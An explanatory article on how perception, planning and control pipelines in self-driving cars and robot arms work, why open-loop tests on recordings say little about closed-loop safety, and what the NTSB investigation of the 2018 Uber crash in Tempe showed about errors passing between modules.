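# Open-loop perception, planning and control in embodied AI, and why it complicates safety assurance

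## What is a perception, planning and control pipeline, and what does "open loop" mean?

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts on the physical world through a machine, such as a self-driving car, a robot arm or a humanoid. The machine's software must turn sensor readings into movement many times a second, and engineers have long divided that work into three jobs. Perception works out where the machine is and what surrounds it. Planning chooses a path or a sequence of movements. Control turns that plan into commands for the steering, the brakes or the motors. Together they make up a pipeline or, in driving, a "stack".

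Despite its name, the pipeline runs as a loop when the machine is operating. When a car steers left, its cameras point somewhere else, and the next round of perception starts from that new view. A system is closed loop when its actions change what it senses next and it acts again on the new input. Learned models, mostly neural networks, now carry out much of this loop, and in some machines nearly all of it. Yet much of the evidence about those models comes from recordings, or from tests of one part alone, where a model's outputs can't change its next input. That mismatch is a large part of why the safety of these machines is hard to establish.

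### One cycle in a self-driving car

The driving stack Autoware is a convenient example because it is open source. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Design Space Exploration in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes its workflow as five stages (sensing, localization, perception, planning and control), with around 80 interconnected programs in a typical driving scenario.

The pipeline starts with sensing. *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (He and Shi, 2025) describes a full-size car with seven cameras that take 42 to 120 frames a second and a LiDAR (a scanner that measures distance with laser light) that delivers about 115,000 points ten times a second. Localization uses the laser points, along with satellite and motion readings, to estimate the car's position and heading. It matches the points against a stored map, so it relies on the street still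 looking like the map. Perception takes the same points plus the camera images and outputs a list of objects, usually as 3D boxes with a type and a speed.

Planning takes the car's position, the object list and the route, and outputs a trajectory, which specifies where the car should be at each moment over the next few seconds. It treats the object list as complete and recent. Control compares the trajectory with the car's actual position and speed and outputs steering and acceleration commands, on the assumption that the tyres and brakes will respond as they did when engineers tuned the controller.

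The stages run at different rates. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yano and Azumi, 2026) describes a representative Autoware configuration in which localization has a 20 ms deadline, object tracking runs on a 100 ms timer, and control runs on a 30 ms timer.

How often a stage runs is separate from how old its information is. On He and Shi's car, the software took an average of 522 ms to turn sensor data into a planning decision: 91 ms for preprocessing, 31 for localization, 281 for perception and 119 for planning. Passing messages between programs accounted for 369 ms of the total. At 40 miles an hour, the car travels more than nine metres in 522 ms. A controller can issue a new command every 30 ms and still be following a path based on sensor data that is about half a second old.

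I wouldn't generalise from that figure, because it describes one car, one computer and a release from March 2024.

He and Shi were also arguing for a faster messaging system of their own. Their 99th-percentile delay for the whole chain, 1,037 ms, is exactly the sum of the four stages' 99th percentiles. It therefore describes a cycle in which every stage is slow at once, and it probably overstates how often the car is a full second behind. Other measurements also show slow perception. *ADPerf* (2025), a study of driving-software performance, found that Autoware's obstacle detection took 128 ms on average in simulation, too slow for a laser scanner that delivers a frame every 100 ms, and 6.8% of the frames were never processed. Learned systems can be much faster. In *Beyond Planning* (2026), which tests an end-to-end driving model, perception takes about 16 ms of a 50 ms cycle.

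### One cycle in a robot arm

Suppose a robot arm has to put a cup on a shelf. In a conventional design, perception receives a camera image and outputs the cup's position and orientation, which are only useful if the camera's place relative to the arm is known exactly. Planning outputs a grasp and a series of joint angles that reach it without hitting anything, which remain valid as long as nobody moves the cup. Control drives each motor towards its next angle, using sensors in the joints to correct any error.

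Many newer robot arms use a vision-language-action model (VLA) for perception and planning. It takes images and a language instruction and outputs robot actions. The VLA usually predicts an action chunk, a sequence of future actions based on a single observation, which the motor controllers carry out. According to *Leap-VLA* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), the meaning of a scene (which objects are there, roughly where they are, and what the task requires) changes about once a second, while reacting to contact, drift and moving objects takes 20 to 50 updates a second. An arm therefore needs both slowly and rapidly updated information, which has shaped how engineers build VLAs.

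### The loop as four equations

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, write the loop in a form that fits both machines:

- Sensing: o = g(s, e)
- Perception: ŝ = h(o)
- Policy: u = π(ŝ)
- Dynamics: s′ = f(s, u)

Here s is the true state of the machine and its surroundings, such as the car's position and speed and the distance to the vehicle ahead. The letter e stands for everything else that affects a sensor reading, such as glare or dirt on the lens, and is drawn at random from a distribution E that nobody fully knows. The sensor, g, turns s and e into an observation o, such as a camera image or a laser scan. Perception, h, turns the observation into ŝ ("s-hat"), an estimate of the state. The policy, π, maps the estimate to an action u, so it includes both planning and control. The dynamics, f, are the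 physics that determine the next state, s′, from the current state and the action. The cycle then repeats with s′ as the new s.

Peper and colleagues use a simulated toy car that has to rock its way out of a valley. Its state s consists of its position and velocity. A neural network (h) estimates the position from a picture of the scene, a second network (π) chooses to push left, push right or do nothing, and the simulator (f) moves the car.

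Substituting each equation into the next gives the whole loop in one line:

s′ = f(s, π(h(g(s, e))))

The true state s appears twice. It affects the policy only through the sensor and the perception model, but it affects the physics directly. If the estimated state ŝ contains no pedestrian, the car won't brake for one, but whether it hits someone depends on s.

The four lines omit delay, but on He and Shi's car, planning decisions use sensor data that is about half a second old on average. They also omit memory, though real perception software tracks objects over many frames. For driving, the bigger simplification is in f. Peper and colleagues treat the policy and the dynamics as known and deterministic, and put all the uncertainty into sensing and perception. That is reasonable for a toy car in a valley, but on a city street f has to include how other drivers and pedestrians respond to the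 car, and nobody can write that function down.

### Three ways to build it

The oldest design divides the pipeline into modules, with separate software for each equation. Stanley, the car that won the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge (a desert race for driverless vehicles), had about thirty modules, according to *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020). Engineers decide exactly what passes between the modules. When the car drives incorrectly, they can check the object list and then the trajectory to find the module at fault.

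The drawback is that later stages lose whatever the engineers leave out of ŝ. Tampuu and colleagues give the example of a ball rolling into the road. The car should slow down on a residential street, because a child may follow the ball, but on a motorway braking hard may be more dangerous than hitting it. To handle both cases, someone must have made "ball" a detectable type of object, and someone else must have given it a different cost in each setting. Information about a detection's certainty is often lost at the same handover.

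An end-to-end planner is a driving model that developers train as one system, from sensor input to a planned path or control command. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) write that the term in its narrowest sense means a network that goes straight from camera to steering, but that many influential recent systems keep a good deal of internal structure. These systems are still end-to-end because the training objective ties that structure to the final driving behaviour.

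UniAD, described in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023), is the standard example. The model first converts images from several cameras into a single bird's-eye feature map of the surroundings. One component detects and tracks road users, and another identifies lanes, crossings and drivable area. A third forecasts several possible paths for each road user, and a fourth predicts which patches of ground will be occupied. A planner then takes a simple command (left, right or straight on) and outputs waypoints, and a final optimisation step moves the path away from ground predicted to be occupied.

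UniAD merges h with the planning half of π and leaves control outside, so a separate controller must still steer the car along the waypoints. Engineers can still decode the estimate ŝ from the network as boxes, maps and forecasts, but the components mostly exchange "queries", which are lists of learned numbers, and the planner also reads the feature map directly. A correctly decoded box is therefore weak evidence that the planned path took account of that object.

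VLAs go further and merge h and π into one model, which takes an observation and an instruction and outputs actions. Developers usually start with a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text from the internet. *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, a white paper from a new nonprofit, the Physical AI Safety Institute, describes one popular method. Tokens are the word fragments the model reads and writes, and developers redefine the least-used ones as movements. They then train the model on recordings of people operating a robot remotely, until it outputs tokens that reproduce what those people did.

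Another approach adds a smaller network, called an "action expert", to produce the movements. *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)* (2026) groups well-known robot models by how they join the parts. RT-2 and OpenVLA retrain the entire vision-language model, π0 trains an action expert jointly with it, and GR00T N1 leaves the language model unchanged and trains the action part together with the rest of the system.

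All of these models are large, which makes them slow. *UniFS* (2026) puts the control rate of VLAs built on large vision-language models at 1 to 10 updates a second, well short of the 20 to 50 that Yang and colleagues call for. Some designs therefore pair a slow reasoning model with a fast action model. Yang and colleagues report that in Helix, a humanoid-robot system, a model with 7 billion parameters runs 7 to 9 times a second and passes a single list of numbers to a model with 80 million parameters, which runs 200 times a second. The gap is much narrower in *NebulaVLA* (2026), where the two rates are about 10 and 20 updates a second. According to *Asynchronous Fast-Slow Vision-Language-Action Policies for Whole-Body Robotic Manipulation* (2025), most two-model systems still run both models in step, so the slow one limits the speed of the fast one.

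When the halves run independently, the fast model combines a new observation with an interpretation of an older one. Yang and colleagues tested a model whose halves had been trained in step. On one set of simulated tasks, its success rate fell from 97.5% with matched timing to 61.4% when the slow half updated only every two seconds. Training the fast half on interpretations of varying age recovered most of the loss.

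| Architecture | What it merges | What an engineer can inspect between sensor and motor |
|---|---|---|
| Separate modules | Nothing: h and π each have their own software | Position, object list, trajectory |
| End-to-end planner such as UniAD | h and the planning part of π | Decoded boxes, maps and forecasts; waypoints |
| VLA | h and π | The action chunk, plus any text the model writes |
| VLA with slow and fast models | h and π, split again by speed | The same, plus whatever passes between the two models |

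None of these designs includes g or f, which depend on the sensors, the weather and the physical world. Anyone who tests a learned model has to get them from a real road, a simulator or a recording.

### Three uses of "open loop"

In control engineering, "open loop" means control without feedback. A toaster on a timer heats for two minutes whether the bread is frozen or already burnt. It uses no observation o and no state estimate ŝ, so its action depends only on the clock.

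In open-loop evaluation, the model receives a recorded observation and outputs an action or a path, and a program scores the output, typically by its distance from what the human driver did. The next observation comes from the recording whatever the model chose, so in the equations, f never acts on the model's u. Tampuu and colleagues explain why this matters for a model that learns by imitation. If the human always drove near the centre of the lane, the recording has no example of getting back from the edge, and a car under the model's control may well drift there. Such tests are cheap and easy to repeat, and researchers have often run them on nuScenes, the collection of recorded drives on which Hu and colleagues evaluated UniAD.

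In open-loop execution, the machine itself carries out a planned sequence of actions without using new observations along the way. During that time, f keeps running while g and h contribute nothing. The execution horizon is the number of actions in a chunk that the robot carries out before it plans again, and it determines how long the robot runs open loop. Yang and colleagues' model predicts 20 actions at a time, which would take one second at 20 actions a second if the robot carried out the whole chunk. In their best-performing setting, it plans again at every step.

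Cars also have open-loop stretches. *Beyond Planning* compares a car that holds its last command until perception delivers a new result with one that keeps correcting in between. At 20 perception updates a second, the two behave alike. At five a second, with a delay of a tenth of a second, the car that holds its command drives much worse, while the other's driving score hardly changes. Some emergency manoeuvres are also partly open loop. The fallback stop in Yano and Azumi's Autoware configuration uses dead reckoning, in which the car estimates its position from its own motion. They list duplicate localization, planning and control software for this stop, but no duplicate object detection.

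A machine can be open-loop in one respect and closed-loop in another. While an arm runs through a chunk, its motor controllers keep correcting the joint angles. If the cup has moved, they will still bring the gripper accurately to the cup's old position.

### What assurance has to establish

Safety assurance is the work of building justified confidence that a system will be safe enough in use. It usually produces a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a vehicle, the stated use includes an operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of road, weather, speed and location conditions in which the system is meant to work.

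Safety involves more than avoiding collisions. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot manipulation, covers safety problems that include harm to people and objects, steps done in a dangerous order, hazardous instructions, and states from which the robot can't recover.

Deployed robots and self-driving cars are closed-loop systems overall, because they keep observing the scene as they act and correct many of their own mistakes. The assurance problem comes from relying on open-loop tests, which score a system on recordings, and from periods of operation when the system acts without using new observations. Both can apply to the same system. For example, developers may test a policy only on recordings, then have it control a real robot arm by running long sequences of actions, called chunks, without new observations. The tests provide no evidence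 about how the policy's actions change the scene, and the policy can't detect those changes during a chunk.

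## How does an error in one part become a dangerous action by the whole?

Developers usually grade a perception model with an average, such as the share of pedestrians it finds across a set of labelled images. Two cars whose detectors have the same average can have very different crash risks, because the average gives a miss at five metres the same weight as a miss at two hundred and doesn't show whether misses are isolated or clustered. It also leaves out the planning and control software, which may correct an error or make it worse.

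### The same mistake can be harmless or fatal

A perception error is a gap between the true state s and the estimate ŝ. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021), which describes a way to check perception software while a car is driving, classifies these errors by their consequences. If the software misses an object, the planner may steer into it. If it gets an object's speed wrong, the car may keep the wrong distance. A "ghost", an object that isn't there, mostly causes needless braking or swerving, and the paper classes it as a comfort problem. That seems to understate the risk, because Uber's engineers worried enough about false alarms to make their test car wait before braking hard, and the delay played a part in the Tempe crash described below.

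Distance also matters. *The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety case for perception software, points out that missing a vehicle may be hazardous when it is close but benign when it is far away. Its argument therefore uses patterns of error, such as a missed vehicle within 20 metres, instead of the total number of errors. A detector that gets better at detecting distant cars and slightly worse at detecting near ones could have a higher average score and still be more dangerous.

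A single symptom can also have several causes. According to *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a missed detection may come from a model that generalises poorly, degraded sensor input or bad timing between components. The paper separately lists "blind regions", which are whole areas the car can't observe, for instance because of where its sensors sit. The car misses everything in a blind region at once, so these misses aren't independent.

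### Ten missed frames

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres a second. Its detector processes ten frames a second and misses a pedestrian in 5% of them, and harm follows if it misses ten in a row.

Ten frames last one second, during which the car covers 13.9 metres. Braking firmly, at 7 m/s², it needs almost the same distance to stop. If the pedestrian is 25 metres ahead when the misses begin, a car with a working detector can stop in time. After a second without detections, the car has about 11 metres left and hits the pedestrian at roughly 22 km/h, even if it then brakes immediately.

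Suppose a detector misses 5% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of ten in a row is 0.05 to the tenth power, or about 1 in 10 trillion. But if a single cause, such as glare from a low sun, makes all ten frames fail together, the chance is 1 in 20. The detector's measured accuracy is the same in both cases.

Real detectors probably fall in between. In a simple model where q is the chance that a miss follows a miss, the chance that any given ten consecutive frames are all misses is 0.05 × q⁹.

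| Chance that a miss follows a miss (q) | Average run of misses | Chance of ten in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | about 1 frame | 1 in 10 trillion |
| 50% | 2 frames | 1 in 10,000 |
| 90% | 10 frames | 1 in 52 |
| 100% for the whole second | at least 10 frames | 1 in 20 |

Even a little glare can make an estimate that assumes independent misses far too low. If only one miss in fifty belongs to a one-second blackout, the chance of ten misses in a row is about 1 in 1,000, which is ten billion times that estimate.

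*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) provides some experimental evidence that a perception system's accuracy score can keep rising after it has stopped affecting safety. Its simulations varied how often a car detected the vehicle it was following and how long the gaps in detection lasted. More frequent detection reduced collisions only until the car was detecting the other vehicle about 75% of the time. The length of the gaps had a much larger effect. These were simulated errors in a simple driving task, so the 75% figure shouldn't be applied to real streets.

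A test set of unrelated photographs can't show whether misses cluster over time, because it contains no consecutive frames. Recorded drives have consecutive frames, but they also need to include enough low sun, rain and dark clothing to show which conditions cause the clustering.

### What the later stages do with an error

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, set out the standard engineering terms for this process. A fault is the underlying cause, such as a design mistake. It produces an error, an incorrect value inside the system. The error becomes a failure if it reaches the outside world as wrong behaviour. There may be time to catch the error before that happens.

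In a car, the tracker often keeps a missed detection from affecting the planner. *Failing to Learn* (2017) notes that detectors can lose an object from one frame to the next even when little has moved. The tracker can use earlier frames to estimate where the missing object should be. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) analyses a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The tracker drops the vehicle from the planner's list after nine consecutive misses, and the researchers calculate that five more, fourteen in total, lead to a crash. The tracker therefore removes most of the danger from scattered misses but very little from long runs.

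A controller can allow for perception errors by acting on the worst plausible case. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, simulated a car that used two neural networks to keep its lane and its distance from the vehicle ahead in varying weather. They took 45 scenarios in which the car had become unsafe and added a step between perception and control. For each perception output, this step estimated the range of true states that could have produced it, then passed the riskiest one to the controller. The car stayed safe in 33 of the 45 scenarios, and in those 33 it took on average only 2.8% longer to finish. The researchers attribute the other 12 to cases where their estimated range didn't fully match the perception model's real behaviour. The method therefore depends on knowing how wrong perception can be, which is hardest to know in unfamiliar conditions.

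Later stages can just as easily let an error through. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot told to move to a pallet. The robot is travelling at 1.2 metres a second and needs 0.95 metres to stop, including a safety margin, but its view is blocked and it can rely on only 0.8 metres of clear space. An out-of-date map makes the aisle look clear. The planner proposes a shortcut, a filter for harmful instructions finds nothing wrong with "move to the target pallet", and the motor controller carries out the command because it also treats the map as valid. The example is invented, and Or runs a company in this field and argues for an extra authorisation step before robots act. It still shows why several approvals may add little protection, since none of these checks tested whether the map was right.

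The chance that a car mishandles a hazard can be written as a sum:

P(mishandled) = P(perception works) × P(policy fails, given that perception works) + P(perception fails) × P(policy fails, given that perception fails)

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) applies this kind of model to hazards at junctions. In its results, perception rarely failed, so most of the risk came from the driving policy mishandling hazards that the car had detected correctly and on time. The paper describes this as defence in depth, because a perception failure causes an accident only if the policy also fails on the same hazard.

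That conclusion depends on the failure rates assumed. In an invented example, perception fails on 1 hazard in 1,000, and the policy fails in half of those cases. The policy also fails on 1 in 10,000 of the hazards it receives correctly. Perception failures then account for about five times as much risk as everything else. Testing the two parts separately can't measure the most important quantity, which is how often the policy fails when perception already has.

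### Nobody can write the requirement in pixels

*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) describes a well-established way for safety engineers to deal with interacting parts. They decide how much risk is tolerable for the whole system, then set targets for each subsystem. This requires them to state what each part must do. For a brake, they can specify how much force it must produce and how quickly.

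A pedestrian detector should detect every pedestrian, but its input is a grid of numbers, and nobody can write down a rule for which grids contain a pedestrian. Any attempt soon runs into hard cases such as people half hidden behind vans, people on posters and people pushing bicycles. *The missing link* formally defines a misperception as an output that differs from T(x), the correct answer for the input x, but using this definition requires already having T. In practice, people supply T by labelling images one at a time, so engineers can check the detector only against those examples, not against a rule that covers every image it will receive.

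"Do not hit anyone" is much easier to define, because it concerns physical positions. Miao and colleagues do this for lane keeping. With L as the width of the lane, they call a state unsafe if the car is L/2 or more from the lane's centre. A collision can be defined in the same way, as any state in which the car and a person occupy the same space. No pixels come into it. (A workable requirement also needs assumptions about other people, since no car can avoid someone who steps out a metre in front of it.)

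No single part can meet this requirement, because whether the car hits someone depends on the sensors, perception, the policy and the physics together. Miao and colleagues point out that specifications make it possible to test software units separately and to reason in steps, for example, that if perception stays within these limits, the controller will keep the car safe. One response is to work backwards from the safe behaviour of the whole loop to the perception errors it can tolerate, which gives a "perception contract".

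Without such a link, it is hard even to say how far perception falls short. The National Academies report contrasts the 5% error rate that counts as excellent on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, with the failure rates below one in a billion that engineers expect from critical subsystems. It describes the gap as essentially impossible to close through statistical learning alone. The gap is clearly large, but the first rate counts wrong labels on single images, while the second counts failures of a subsystem in use. In the ten-frame example, a 5% error rate was compatible with a failure rate anywhere from 1 in 20 to 1 in 10 trillion.

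### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across four lanes of road away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with experimental software by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, and it had an operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

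The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) away. The software tracked her until the crash but kept changing how it classified her.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
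| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and in its path |

The software used the labels to predict movement. It normally assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane, and combined this goal with the object's earlier positions. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. The woman was walking across the road the whole time, but after each change the software had no record that she had moved.

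The software never labelled the woman a pedestrian. A steady "pedestrian" label might have helped. By default, the software didn't predict that pedestrians would cross away from a crosswalk, but it could sometimes predict a crossing from a person's measured speed if the label stayed the same.

An object detector scored only on locating objects could have done well on this sequence. The mistake became dangerous when the prediction software discarded the evidence of the pedestrian's movement. At 1.5 seconds, the car planned to pass to her right, treating her as stationary. She was walking from left to right, and 0.3 seconds later the plan no longer worked.

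The car then delayed braking, as it was designed to do in an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 m/s² or for a very abrupt change in braking. The software held back from braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms might cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. No warning sounded when the delay began, and it ended 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for the permitted braking to prevent a collision. The design didn't allow hard braking just to make a collision less severe, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

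Uber's main protection in an emergency was the operator. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards it. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond, and concluded that this would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

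The NTSB also looked beyond the operator. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one. It had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely reviewed the video. The investigators also cited research showing that people get worse at noticing failures when an automated system seldom fails. The software and the person watching it therefore aren't independent safeguards. Multiplying the software's failure rate by a typical driver's rate of inattention would underestimate the risk, much as multiplying the probabilities of missing each of the ten frames did.

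Another safeguard, the Volvo's own emergency braking, was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies said that the radars might interfere with each other and that the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its braking system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research in Britain also found in a track test that the standard car would avoid a crash dummy or slow down greatly before hitting it.

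Uber's software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. Bloomfield and Rushby use the term "system failure" for accidents that come from unexpected interactions between parts that are each working as specified. The Tempe crash was partly a system failure in this sense and partly the result of component errors. The wrong labels were errors in perception, but the reset of the pedestrian's tracking history, the one-second wait and the rule against braking only to reduce the severity of an impact were all intended. All three would have passed tests of each part against its own requirements.

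After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed, to allow for people crossing anywhere and to brake without the delay. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* adds that Uber ran a later version on the sensor data from the crash. According to Uber, this version labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and would have begun braking more than four seconds before it. The claim about the label is stronger, because the recording matches what the sensors would have picked up until the car braked. Both results come from a test on a crash that Uber's engineers had just spent months studying.

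### Modules or end-to-end training?

Both sides in the argument over driving software can point to Tempe.

Supporters of modular designs see the investigation as their best evidence. The table of labels and predicted paths exists because each stage produced its own readable output. Investigators could see that the car had detected the woman, predicted her path wrongly and then delayed braking, and Uber could change the rules responsible. If a single network had turned the sensor data into a path, investigators might have known only that the path was bad.

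Bloomfield and Rushby provide the theoretical basis for this position. They argue that when failures must be rarer than about one in a billion uses, testing alone can't provide enough confidence, and engineers also need a near-complete understanding of how the system works. They don't think anyone can currently understand a trained neural network that well. They propose trusting learned parts as little as possible and surrounding them with simpler, conventionally engineered parts that can catch their errors. Engineers can attach such a check at an interface between parts. Miao and colleagues used the interface between perception and control to correct perception outputs before the controller used them.

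The same crash also supports the case for end-to-end training, because much of the failure occurred at an interface between modules. The software had to classify the woman as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or an unknown object, and its developers had written a rule that discarded her tracking history when the classification changed. Modular designs can lose detail at these interfaces, and Guan and colleagues note that developers may also tune perception to detection scores that have little to do with planning. A network trained on the final driving behaviour could learn to use the fact that something is moving across the road without first classifying it. It might also learn to ignore that fact, and there would be no written rule to inspect.

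Supporters of end-to-end training can also argue that the modular interface provides less assurance than it seems to. The learned perception model that produces the object list has no complete specification, because nobody can define "pedestrian" in pixels, so a requirement on the list is less precise than it sounds. Engineers can inspect the model's output after a crash, but beforehand they can only check a sample of it.

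The available evidence is not enough to decide between these positions. There appears to be no public comparison of the two designs' serious crash rates with the same sensors on the same roads. Guan and colleagues warn that progress in driving architectures is hard to interpret when researchers use different benchmarks, and that scores based on closeness to a recorded path are limited evidence of safe driving. The car-following simulations support the complaint that a module's accuracy score can be a poor guide to how well the car drives. The 33 recovered scenarios in Miao and colleagues' experiment support the claim that an interface helps catch errors, but neither experiment compared a modular car with an end-to-end one.

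An end-to-end car could crash less often and still give a safety assessor less to examine, so better results on the road might not settle the argument about assurance. People disagree partly about whether a good statistical record can replace an understanding of how the system works inside, and about how long that record would have to be. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that their own preference has limits here, because a check on a self-driving car usually has to know where the other road users are, which often means using machine learning again. They therefore treat the choice as a spectrum.

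End-to-end systems such as UniAD make the choice even less clear, because engineers can decode the systems' internal estimates but can't assume that the planner uses them. Engineers can test this by removing a pedestrian from the internal estimate and checking whether the planned path changes. If it doesn't, a requirement on that estimate doesn't limit how the car drives.

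## Do tests on recorded data predict how a system will drive?

Open-loop evaluation scores a driving model on recordings of human driving. A model with a good score can propose sensible paths from positions a human driver reached, but on the road it has to propose them from positions it reached itself, possibly after a string of small mistakes.

How well an open-loop score predicts real driving depends on what it measures. Distance from the human driver's path has been a poor predictor when researchers compare different designs. Newer scores that count collisions and progress seem to predict better. Open-loop scores are more useful for comparing versions of one design than for comparing different designs, but none of them measures how safe a car is.

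### How small errors add up

Developers train most of these models by behaviour cloning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. Suppose that in the situations the expert met, the policy picks a wrong action with a small probability ε at each step. Over T steps, it would pick about Tε wrong actions. For ten seconds of driving at ten decisions a second, with ε = 0.001, this is 0.1 wrong actions.

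Ross and Bagnell proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that a policy's errors can do much more harm once it acts on its own outputs. They scored the harm at each step from 0 (none) to 1 (the worst possible) and showed that the policy's total can exceed the expert's by an amount of order T²ε, where T is the number of steps and ε is the policy's error rate on the expert's data. For 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, T²ε is 10, a hundred times the 0.1 obtained by adding up the error rate over the steps.

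The extra factor of T comes from the steps after the first mistake. One wrong action may put the car somewhere the expert never went, such as the edge of the lane, where the policy's low error rate no longer applies. The proof assumes that the car never recovers and incurs the full cost at every remaining step. In that case, the policy has a 9.5% chance of going wrong within 100 steps, and its expected total cost is about 4.9. Doubling the drive to 200 steps raises the expected cost to about 19, nearly four times as much.

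This is a form of distribution shift, a difference between the situations in a model's training or test data and those it encounters in use. An open-loop test estimates ε in the expert's situations, and the bound shows that a low ε there guarantees little about driving in other situations.

Cars can recover from many mistakes. A car that drifts 20 centimetres towards the kerb can usually steer back. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) used this in a training method called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learned policy drives, and the developers record the situations it gets into. An expert gives the right action for each one, the developers retrain the policy on the enlarged dataset, and the cycle repeats.

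DAgger's bound is roughly uTε, where ε is the error rate in the situations the policy itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If u is 3, the bound in the example falls from 10 to 0.3. If the car can't recover, u can be as large as T, which makes the bound quadratic in T again.

The method is awkward to use with a real car, because an imperfect policy has to drive while an expert works out how they would steer a car that isn't responding to them. But the mathematics applies to testing as well as training, so an error rate is much more useful when it is measured in situations the policy reached by itself.

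Some newer theoretical results are more optimistic than this, and others are less. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that learning from recordings doesn't have to produce quadratic growth. Suppose developers train one network to give a high probability to every action in n complete recordings. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the network can represent that behaviour, the chance that the policy departs from the expert anywhere in a new drive is about 1/n, multiplied by a factor for the range of policies the network could have learned. This chance doesn't depend on the length of the drives. The error rate per step is then about 1/(nT), and substituting that for ε in T²ε gives T/n, which grows only in proportion to the length of the drive.

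That argument relies on the policy matching the expert exactly, which is realistic when the choice is between left, right and straight on. A steering angle is a continuous number, so a learned policy is nearly always slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that errors can then grow exponentially with T, even if the machine is stable, meaning that small disturbances die away by themselves. The result covers smooth, deterministic policies that use only the current state. More complex policies can avoid this growth, including some that output action chunks, and so can policies trained on a wide enough range of states.

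These worst-case results all show that a low error on recordings doesn't guarantee good driving, but they don't show how often a model with a low error drives badly. Guan and colleagues add practical reasons why open-loop and closed-loop results disagree. The recorded path is often one of several safe ones, so the score penalises good alternatives. Recorded road users don't respond to the model's choices. Closed-loop results also depend on the controller that follows the planned path. Only experiments can show how much any of this matters.

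### A good score without cameras

For several years, researchers compared end-to-end planners mainly on recorded drives from the nuScenes dataset. They usually reported path error and collision rate. Path error is the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's over the next three seconds. Collision rate is how often the planned path would overlap another road user.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, tested how much these numbers depend on camera images. Ego status is the vehicle's own speed, acceleration and recent path. They trained a small neural network, Ego-MLP, on the car's speed, acceleration and heading, plus a simple driving command, but no images. They compared it with UniAD and with VAD, a planner that represents lanes and road users as lines and points. They also measured how often the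 planned paths hit a kerb.

| Planner | Input | Path error | Collision rate | Paths that hit a kerb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Cameras | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| UniAD | Cameras and ego status | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD | Cameras | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| VAD | Cameras and ego status | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| Ego-MLP | Ego status | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| Straight on at current speed | Ego status | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

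The network without camera input matched the best camera-based planners on the two standard metrics. Continuing straight at the current speed gave a lower path error than either planner achieved from cameras alone. Li and colleagues also fed blank images to a version of VAD that used ego status. Its object detection collapsed, but its planned paths hardly changed. When they set the car's reported speed to 100 metres a second, the paths became highly unrealistic.

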